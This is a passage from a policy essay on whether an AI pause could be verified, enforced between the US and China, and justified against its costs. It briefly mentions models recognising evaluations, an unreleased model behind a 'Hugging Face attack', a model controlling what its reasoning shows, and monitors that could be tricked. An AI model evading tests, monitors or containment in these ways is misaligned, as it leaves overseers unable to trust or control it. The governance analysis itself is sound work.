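Lifland is probably right that a limit on research can't work without complete accounts, though he says his confidence is medium. The accounts would also be useful before any limit existed. They would have shown how much of OpenAI's research stopped in September and when it started again, but SB 53 doesn't require anything like them.

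Even with the accounts, safety research would still be hard to separate from capabilities research, which is also a problem for Larsen and Dean's cap. Auditors can see that a group of chips is training a model, but not always why, so they would need to read project plans and talk to researchers. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic can already do this to some extent.

### Why would the search get harder every year?

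Limits on chips assume that a dangerous model needs a lot of them. Better algorithms reduce the number. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. If that continued, the number of H100s needed to train a model in a month, with abilities equal to those that 10²⁴ FLOP gives today, would fall from

390 to 130 after one year, 43 after two and 14 after three.

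So after about three years, a cluster small enough to stay undeclared could train such a model in a month. The draft's ceiling would still be in force, but the developer would no longer have to exceed it to train the model.

Satellites would become unreliable sooner under a higher ceiling. A month-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 39,000 H100s today, which satellites should be able to detect. At the same rate of progress, an equally capable model would need about 13,000 chips after one year and 4,300 after two, which is too few for satellites to detect reliably. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who might talk, and many more ordinary buildings could hold them.

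Progress doesn't always come at a steady rate. The Transformer design alone cut the required computing power by a factor of about 7, according to the same research. A similar discovery during a pause could reduce the 390 chips to about 54 before inspectors had time to adjust. A new approach to AI that needed far fewer chips could make chip controls useless.

A pause might slow this trend, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments and less chance of profiting from the results. But governments can't count on that. The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but each reduction would bring more small clusters into the search, and eventually ordinary computers owned by the public. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible, and propose restricting the research itself instead.

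### Can anyone verify limits on research?

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on methods for training a model across many scattered sites, since both would make the other checks harder. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities. Officials would ban some of the restricted research and monitor the rest.

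The precedents for controlling research are uncomfortable. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could decide.

Scher, one of the draft's four authors, has since looked at how inspectors could verify such limits. His 2026 paper lists 28 mechanisms. Eight deal with secret projects, twelve with organisations that inspectors know about, five with the use of monitored chips, and three with keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. He considers five of the 28 useful support for verification, but not verification in the usual sense. In one of these five, national leaders publicly tell officials that secret AI work is a serious offence.

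The main difficulty is that research can need very few chips. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100s provide. The MIRI draft lets clusters up to twice that size go undeclared, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of eight H100s.

Three things make the problem more manageable. Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which work. Few people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and Scher puts the number of people relevant to frontier research at thousands or tens of thousands. Finally, most people and companies obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier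 research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls this figure speculative.

Inspectors would find it easiest to monitor organisations that had moved from frontier research to similar but legal work. They could place auditors there permanently, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at every American nuclear power plant. The organisations could also register their research plans in advance and keep records for inspection. Scher puts the most faith in automated methods, such as having an AI model read all of an organisation's code and report only possible violations. This would protect trade secrets better than a human reader would. But inspectors would have to know that the review took place every time and that nobody had tricked the model, and they would have to trust the model itself. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also had to trust a model when they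 relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse what its own copies had done.

Checks at the large data centres would also be useful. A secret group might discover a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster, but it would want many more chips to make full use of it. Inspectors could review the code for every sizeable training run on monitored chips to look for undeclared methods. They could also test new models for abilities that the permitted methods don't explain, although the results would be less reliable if the models recognised the tests.

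None of this would find a project that stayed entirely hidden. To find one, Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. He suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An international scheme could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family. Such schemes could start quickly, but they would work badly in a country where people expected the state to punish them or their relatives before they could leave.

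Scher warns that governments could misuse many of these mechanisms to spy on people or suppress legitimate research. The risk is small for whistleblower channels, but much larger for software that records everything a researcher does at work and for searches of homes and personal computers. A government could reduce the risk by monitoring only a narrow list of subjects and requiring a judge to approve searches, though this would also give inspectors less information.

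Scher is uncertain how easy research limits would be to verify. He thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, and that it will get worse as AI does more of the research. A secret project today needs skilled people, who might talk, resign or attract attention by disappearing from their usual jobs. If a model could do the research, the project would need little more than chips and a copy of the model's weights. Inspectors could monitor AI models more closely than it would be acceptable to monitor people, but only on chips they had found. With fewer people involved, whistleblowers and interviews, the checks governments could use soonest, would be less useful. Verification would depend more on monitoring chips, which still needs years of development.

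## Would rival countries keep to a pause?

Inspectors can expose a violation, but a government's willingness to comply depends on what it expects to gain by cheating and how it thinks its rivals would respond if they found out. The governments that matter most for frontier AI are those of the United States and China. The United States could slow down alone, or the two countries could agree to stop together.

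### What if the United States slowed down alone?

The usual objection to a pause is that China would take the lead. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that Chinese models were six to seven months behind the American frontier, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work closely.

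The second figure starts from computing power. IFP found that the top US companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. ChinaTalk adds other ways to narrow the gap. A company that waits a few months can buy the same practice environments for reinforcement learning much more cheaply and copy efficiency tricks that others paid to discover. It can also read about new methods or steal them.

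If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the US lead substantially but probably not eliminate it.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. Larsen and Dean's cap would cut a company's research compute by a factor of about 4.3. If that reduced the American advantage from 16-fold to 3.7-fold, the lead from compute would become

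13 × ln 3.7 ÷ ln 16 ≈ 6 months.

If Chinese companies still closed half of the lead by following, about three months would remain, which is a short lead for a policy meant to last years.

A complete stop would use up the lead faster, though a six-month lead could still last longer than six months. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and owes 81% of its initial progress to the leader's work. The follower takes 12 months to catch up because it has less left to learn from the stopped leader as the gap closes. Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and calculated the 81% to fit it, so the model isn't independent support for ChinaTalk.

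Several things could overturn the conclusion that a slowdown need not lose the lead:

- Chinese companies may depend less on American work than IFP thinks. In Gan's model, a follower that keeps pace entirely through its own research catches up in six months.
- The slowdown may last too long. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.
- Somebody may steal the leading model. A thief who took it during a pause would wipe out the lead at once.
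- American companies may succeed in blocking distillation. That would widen their lead, but it would also mean that slowing down at home did less to slow China.

Nobody knows yet how well the blocking works. Anthropic says its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but expects attackers to find ways around them. Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, customers can record what it does when it edits files or runs tests on their computers, and ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies have copied most in coding.

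The form of the slowdown also matters. Gan simulated several rules for American companies while China kept racing. Making researchers use older models, which is similar to a waiting period, raised the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 87%. This rule delayed the leader mostly near the end, when its models were most dangerous, and the follower caught up. Limiting research to 5% of compute throughout, with 25% for safety, lowered the chance to 41%. But these figures assume that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 97% under the older-model rule, 86% under the compute limit and 99% in an unrestricted race. The compute limit has the lower risk in both versions, which is a reason to prefer it if China won't cooperate.

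Even a comfortable lead might not persuade Washington to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, describes asking people there how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the worry is more psychological than technical, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

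### Do chip controls make a slowdown safer?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies responded by renting chips abroad and buying smuggled ones. IFP estimates that renting supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggling another fifth, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. Some that already do so need permission by February 17, 2027 to continue, Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

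If China lost both sources, it would keep about 55% of its compute, and the American advantage would rise from 16-fold to about 29-fold. By the same rough rule as before, this would add a little under three months to the lead. The effect would vary a lot between companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles. Moonshot, a smaller company, might go from about six months between major releases to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing power, according to a person familiar with its operations.

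The Commerce Department can also relax its own rules. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump has floated letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips after two or three years, once newer designs have overtaken them. A law would be harder to undo, and Mint reports that a handful of bills to restrict China's access to chips are before Congress. The Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act were both introduced in 2025. The first would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location, and the second would bring rented computing power under export-control law. Nvidia said on November 30 that it had deployed technology to track its chips.

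Secrecy may matter more than hardware, judging by Gan's figures. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the time it needs to catch up, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds only 1.3. The comparison is illustrative, but it is a reason to put at least as much effort into stopping theft and distillation as into controlling chips.

The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, though that will take time. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that only a fifth of the advanced memory made by CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer, is usable. If China succeeds, inspectors will lose the advantage of a supply chain that runs through a few foreign companies.

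Chip controls would make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but they also make an agreement harder by giving China a reason not to join. Amodei's September essay called for both a slowdown and tighter limits on China's chips. In *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Chinese commentators who called the slowdown a way to preserve American dominance. The state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at Trivium, thinks Beijing does take AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

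### Why would an agreement become harder to keep?

Gan's main model is a game between a leader and a follower that are considering a joint pause. The outcomes have values in arbitrary units. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances secretly and the other never responds, the cheat gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. The game then runs as follows:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, they race.
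2. Each country pays for the monitoring in advance. At level m, inspectors would expose a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and each country pays 27m.
3. Each country decides whether to keep to the pause or advance secretly, without seeing what the other has chosen.
4. If inspectors expose a cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2.

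Suppose P is the chance that inspectors expose the cheat in time. Cheating is then worth 3.2 − 2.2P on average, so it doesn't pay if

3.2 − 2.2P ≤ 2.5, or P ≥ 0.32.

How much monitoring this takes depends on how long the other country has to react. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up. A 32% chance of exposing it within that time requires a monitoring level m of about 0.032, which lowers each country's payoff by about 0.86. Each would accept a loss of up to 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from pausing together and from racing, so both agree to the monitoring.

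Data centres keep growing during the pause. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months, but that its research capacity doubles only every year because extra compute brings diminishing returns. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and needs less time to catch up, even though the gap between the two countries looks unchanged because their best models stay the same. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

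Inspectors with less time have to search harder, which costs more. When the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, the necessary monitoring costs the full 1.5. Under Gan's main assumptions, this happens 18.9 months into a planned 36-month pause. After that, neither country gains by paying for enough monitoring to stop the other from cheating. Different assumptions would change this date a lot.

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement holds |
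|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of the control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
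| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never holds |

These results are not forecasts, because Gan says that no evidence guides some of the values in the game, and the monitoring cost is invented. The game also leaves out false alarms and assumes that the leader itself would need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage by cheating. The follower might also catch up without winning. In the simulation, the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after its scheduled restart, so cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

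The standard of deterrence is also low. A 32% chance of exposure means that two out of three secret programmes would succeed. Suppose the countries wanted to reduce that to one in ten. At the start of the pause, they would need

m = ln 10 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.19,

which would cost each of them about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 they would be willing to pay. A government that feared losing its independence would hardly accept a two-thirds chance that its rival could get away with it.

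The threat to restart may not be believable either. Gan also ran the game with an 80% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the figure from the simulation. At first, the leader would rather let a cheating follower win than join the race, so the threat does not deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. An agreement may therefore be hardest to enforce when a race would be most dangerous.

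The idea of a shrinking response time is more useful than the dates because it suggests a remedy, which is to stop the growth of computing power as well as training. If neither country added chips, a secret programme would gain nothing by waiting for more of them. Such a freeze would limit the service companies could offer their customers, and better algorithms could still shorten the response time. But any pause meant to last more than a year or two probably needs a freeze on computing power.

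### Could the threat of sabotage enforce a pause?

In Gan's game, the only punishment for cheating is that the other country resumes racing. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on a harsher threat. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. They think states are already in this position, and they want to make it more stable, for example by making clear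 in advance which actions would bring which response, and by keeping data centres away from cities.

A threat has the advantage of not needing the other side's agreement, so it could restrain a country that refused to join a pause or left one.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak, however. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes dangerous. Much of the relevant research also needs few chips. A state that waited for proof might act too late, so it would be tempted to attack early, on poor evidence. Sabotage might also achieve little if the developer had copied the model's weights elsewhere. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in their Threat of Sabotage scenario, which seems right, because bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

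The threat of sabotage would also make inspection harder. A government that expected an attack would spread its chips among hidden sites, and a register of data centres would also serve as a list of targets. Gan cites Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who note that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary. Sabotage makes more sense as a last resort to back up an inspected agreement than as a replacement for one, since the agreement would at least define what counted as cheating.

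### Two routes to a deal

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China reach an agreement. Scholefield, Martin and Barten, two of whom work for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Both agreements rely on inspections, but they stop AI development for different reasons.

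| | Plan A | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The United States and China | An international network of AI safety institutes |
| What triggers a stop | AI as capable as the top human experts, in 2035 in the scenario | A judgement that the risk is unacceptable |
| What auditors check | Chips, data centres and research | Models, information security and company management |
| How long the stop lasts | Five years, until 2040 | No fixed length |

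In Plan A, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause six years later and train models only in audited clusters. The pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as the agreement holds in Gan's main example. For it to last that long, the countries would have to make monitoring much cheaper or limit the growth of computing power.

The scenario puts the international agreement before serious regulation at home. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it might be better to begin with American rules and extend them to other countries. Lifland now favours an immediate pause, which would also start in the United States, and he thinks it would show China that the United States is serious. Negotiators would then seek either Plan A or MIRI's draft agreement.

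Starting at home would test the auditors and limits before a treaty depended on them. But the United States could give up some of its lead before China had promised anything.

The conditional treaty would require less at the outset. Developers using more than a certain amount of training compute would have to pass audits, and would stop only if the results were bad enough. Scholefield and colleagues found that earlier proposals set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range.

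Countries could sign such a treaty without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, but they would have to agree when an auditor wanted to stop a particular company. If a network that included China ordered the leading American company to stop, Washington would suspect that the decision was political. The institutes that Scholefield and colleagues name are in the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, and a network without China could not restrain Chinese companies.

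The treaty also depends on using tests to judge risk, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the science of doing so is immature. They quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that tests can't yet certify a system as safe. Plan A has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because the two countries would have to agree on when AI had reached the level of top experts. Rivals could check limits on compute more easily than they could check how risky a system is or whether it matches top experts.

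### Did earlier moratoria hold?

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons from November 1958 until the end of August 1961, while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no agreed inspections. Each country monitored the others with its own instruments, including seismometers and aircraft that collected radioactive particles. These instruments could detect large explosions in the atmosphere but could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake.

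The pause gradually weakened. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. American scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which their government did not count as tests. The Soviet Union announced on August 30, 1961, that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb two days later. By the end of October it had set off the largest bomb in history. The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks of the first Soviet explosion and atmospheric testing the following April.

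This is close to the problem in Gan's model. The Soviet Union could prepare its tests while the visible pause continued, and it had a head start when the pause ended. But hostile powers kept the pause for nearly three years without inspections. In 1963 the same three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, where each could detect violations on its own. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. AI training is more like underground testing, since much of it happens in buildings that outsiders can't see into.

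Scientists organised the moratorium on recombinant DNA themselves. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Nobody inspected laboratories, but researchers seem to have complied. The field was small, and they needed the approval of journals and funders. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California ended the moratorium for most experiments and called instead for safety precautions, with stricter ones for riskier work.

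That pause held for seven months, in a field with little commercial competition. It ended because researchers had agreed on something better, which is how supporters hope an AI pause would end. But it could not stop secret government work. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a hidden biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for certain "gain-of-function" research, experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread among mammals. It asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily. Enforcing the rule through grants was simple because the government was paying for the work. Officials later exempted about half of the roughly 20 affected projects. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such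 proposals. The pause never bound foreign or private laboratories.

The two biological pauses show that researchers will stop for a while if the forbidden experiments are clearly defined and somebody is working on rules to replace the ban. They are weak evidence of how rivals would act if they expected a military advantage. The nuclear case is the closest precedent for a pause between the United States and China. It gives some hope for a pause of a year or two but much less for one of five years, especially since a company that stops training can keep its staff, code and chips ready to restart.

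### What had diplomacy produced by December 2026?

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. The two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

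Around November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That would help prepare for an agreement, since each side would learn what the other considers dangerous. But when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, they had not yet settled the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working or that the November round had taken place.

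The Shenzhen meeting produced one new understanding. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. This could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it does not limit training, and Bessent mentioned no way to check compliance.

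The two leaders disagreed more about rules. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the same summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. Neither leader proposed a pause, though Trump's statement doesn't strictly rule one out, because two governments could agree to pause without a global regulator.

Britain is trying a wider forum, the G20 group of major economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he would use the country's 2027 presidency of the group to broker an agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that the world was near a dangerous tipping point. He cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially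 more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

Burnham wants leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on November 27 and 28, 2027. It would commit them to keeping humans in control, making developers report risks and incidents, letting independent experts assess companies, and directing AI towards public benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. None of these commitments would stop a training run, so the compact is closer to an international version of the disclosure and testing laws than to a pause, though shared incident reports and independent assessors would help enforce a pause.

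The compact is still a proposal, and few people know what form it would take, according to a Politico report relayed by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Britain takes over the G20 presidency at the Miami summit later in December, and the AI Security Institute is due to publish draft technical standards before then. Politico expects Burnham to start with private talks and avoid any substantial move in Miami. One person familiar with the British discussions described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could work for common standards, but a pause would fail without the United States and China.

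## Would a pause be worth its costs?

Even if the United States and China both kept to a pause, people would wait longer for any benefits from the next models, and some authority would have the power to restrict what researchers build. Supporters think the extra time would be worth these drawbacks. Some opponents take the danger just as seriously, but expect a pause to waste the time or to make things worse when it ends.

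### How much safety would extra time buy?

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two would help greatly now, but that a pause made little sense in 2023. Amodei wrote that working on the alignment of 2023 models would have been like studying human psychology by running experiments on bacteria. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, companies would use the extra time to run their operations more carefully, improve alignment and interpretability, and test models for longer.

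He has a point about 2023, when no model could have organised anything like the Hugging Face attack. But some of the work a pause makes time for doesn't need strong models. In 2023, engineers could have started on secure monitoring features for chips, and legislators could have started on incident reporting.

The AI Futures Project thinks it will take many years to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Lifland writes that its researchers don't believe anyone is only a year or two away, even if AI speeds up the safety research.

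Part of the disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. Cutting a 20% risk of catastrophe to 10% would be a large reduction, but hardly anyone would accept a 10% risk from another industry. But Amodei also claims that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even the standards Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate".

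Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research lowers the risk. In 2026, researchers gained the Jacobian lens, and within six months OpenAI's flagship model became much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Safety research is easier when the models stop changing. That is a reason to pause capabilities whether Amodei or Lifland is right, but it doesn't determine how long the pause should last. If Lifland is right, a one-year pause would be useful mainly because it would give governments time to negotiate a longer one.

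### What would a year's delay cost?

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, as Amodei believes, then a delay would also lead to preventable deaths.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to make AI risk a serious subject with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it has a chance x of killing everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy as long as

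(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

This number compares launching now with never launching, so it is an argument against a permanent ban but has little bearing on a pause. It also depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%.

A one-year delay needs a different sum. Suppose that 8.2 billion people are alive, that 170,000 of them die each day, and that advanced AI would prevent 80% of those deaths as soon as it arrived. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill everyone, that every life counts equally, and that the pause delays the AI by exactly a year. The delay then costs

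0.8 × 170,000 × 365 ≈ 50 million lives,

and 50 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.6%.

To break even, the pause must cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.4%. This estimate slightly overstates the harm of waiting, because AI that ended in catastrophe would not have saved those 50 million people. Changing the other assumptions affects the result much more.

| Assumption | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
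|---|---|
| As above | 0.6 points |
| AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths in that year | 0.08 points |
| 100 future people count for each person alive | 0.006 points |
| Future people count, and AI would also remove a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.1 points |
| One person in 40 dies each year | 2 points |

The second row is more realistic than the first for the early years, because new treatments need clinical trials and then factories. Bostrom makes this point himself about AI that falls just short of AGI. The third row shows why people who care about future generations usually tolerate long delays. The fourth row limits that argument, because if AI would protect humanity from nuclear war or an engineered plague, waiting for it endangers future people too.

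The last row is the death rate in Bostrom's own timing model. He gives everybody the same yearly chance of dying, which is 1 in 40 because he assumes an average of 40 remaining years. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a yearly chance of about 1 in 130. Using the same chance for everybody is harmless over several decades, but it makes a short pause look more than three times as deadly as it would be.

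How long it is worth waiting depends heavily on the death rate. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a fifth each year. The first year lowers it to 16%, a gain of 4 points. Later years gain less, and waiting stops being worthwhile when the gain from another year is smaller than the loss from deaths during it. That happens after nine years with the real death rate and after four with the rate Bostrom uses. If research removed only a hundredth of the risk each year, the first year would gain 0.2 points and waiting would never be worthwhile. If research halved the risk each year, waiting would be worthwhile for five years. Bostrom also finds that very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch, and he usually arrives at a delay of less than ten years.

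He also argues that developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers could learn most from the finished system. But his model assumes that the catastrophe happens at launch, and the Hugging Face attack came mostly from an unreleased model. A company that built AGI and kept it in-house for a year would have to contain it and protect it from theft throughout that year.

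People also differ in what they have to gain from speed. The old and the sick can't wait long, and Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off favours speed. But people's views don't always match what they stand to gain. Häggström is 58, so he has more reason to hurry than a young person, yet in *Full Speed Ahead* he calls arguments for acceleration abhorrent.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist. He says in a preface to the online version that a full verdict would have to consider other factors. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. This difference is a reason not to leave the timing to whoever is building the AI.

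### Would progress jump when the pause ended?

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* covers a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause would help. Many of them worried about overhang, the stored-up progress that companies could use all at once when a ban on large training runs ended.

Gradual progress is safer because developers can learn from each model before they build the next. The essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that a sudden jump in capabilities leaves much less time to see what an AI is doing, work out how to improve it and intervene. It attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to such jumps.

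The AI boom after 2022 is a rough precedent. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* attributes it to an overhang of untapped potential. Chip manufacturing was already an enormous industry when demand from AI arrived, much as homes and offices already had computers and modems when the web appeared. An industry with spare capacity can evidently move very fast once somebody finds a use for that capacity.

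A pause doesn't have to leave companies with a stockpile of chips, though, if governments also freeze computing power and lift the limits in steps. Companies buy chips because they expect to use them, so a pause that looked likely to last would also reduce their orders. Ideas are harder to limit, because researchers can find many of them with few chips and would keep doing so unless the pause covered research too. The objection is therefore strong against the pause the 2023 letter asked for, but much weaker against a gradually rising cap on research compute.

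It also assumes that progress would be gradual if nobody paused. That was reasonable in 2023, but it is less so if AI is already speeding up its own development, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests. The biggest jump might then come from letting AI improve itself, which would give people who fear sudden jumps a reason to support limiting the pace of AI development.

### Leicht's case for pacing

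Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, dislikes pauses but wants the government to be able to slow AI down. In *Press Play To Continue*, published in March 2026, he called pausing "bad policy and worse politics". *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* summarises his policy argument as a claim that things are going fairly well, since there is little unused computing power that could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities, several developers compete, and liberal democracies control the supply chain. On this argument, the world might restart from a worse position after a pause.

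*Contra Leicht* objects that this treats a pause like a fresh draw from a fixed set of possible futures. The objection is fair, because governments could use the time to improve their chances. But their chances could also get worse, since democracies might no longer control the supply chain in five years if China learns to make its own advanced chips.

By November, Leicht had worked out an alternative, pacing, which he compares to "flattening the curve" in an epidemic (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026). He worries less about any one danger than about AI advancing faster than people can respond to it. Cyber defenders may still be dealing with Claude Mythos when an equally capable open model comes out, and Congress can take longer to pass a bill than a company takes to replace its model.

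Leicht thinks even people who oppose safety regulation could support slowing AI progress. Their worst case is a panic in which the government takes the technology away from Silicon Valley, and slower progress makes a panic less likely. He expects politicians to slow AI down soon in any case. If nobody has prepared a good method, he thinks they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a company or two.

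Leicht wants to combine three methods in sequence. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, safety gates require companies to meet a standard before they continue, and speed limits allow only a limited amount of progress at a time. He admits that input limits look fairly easy to game, and that most ways of pacing are almost unworkable today.

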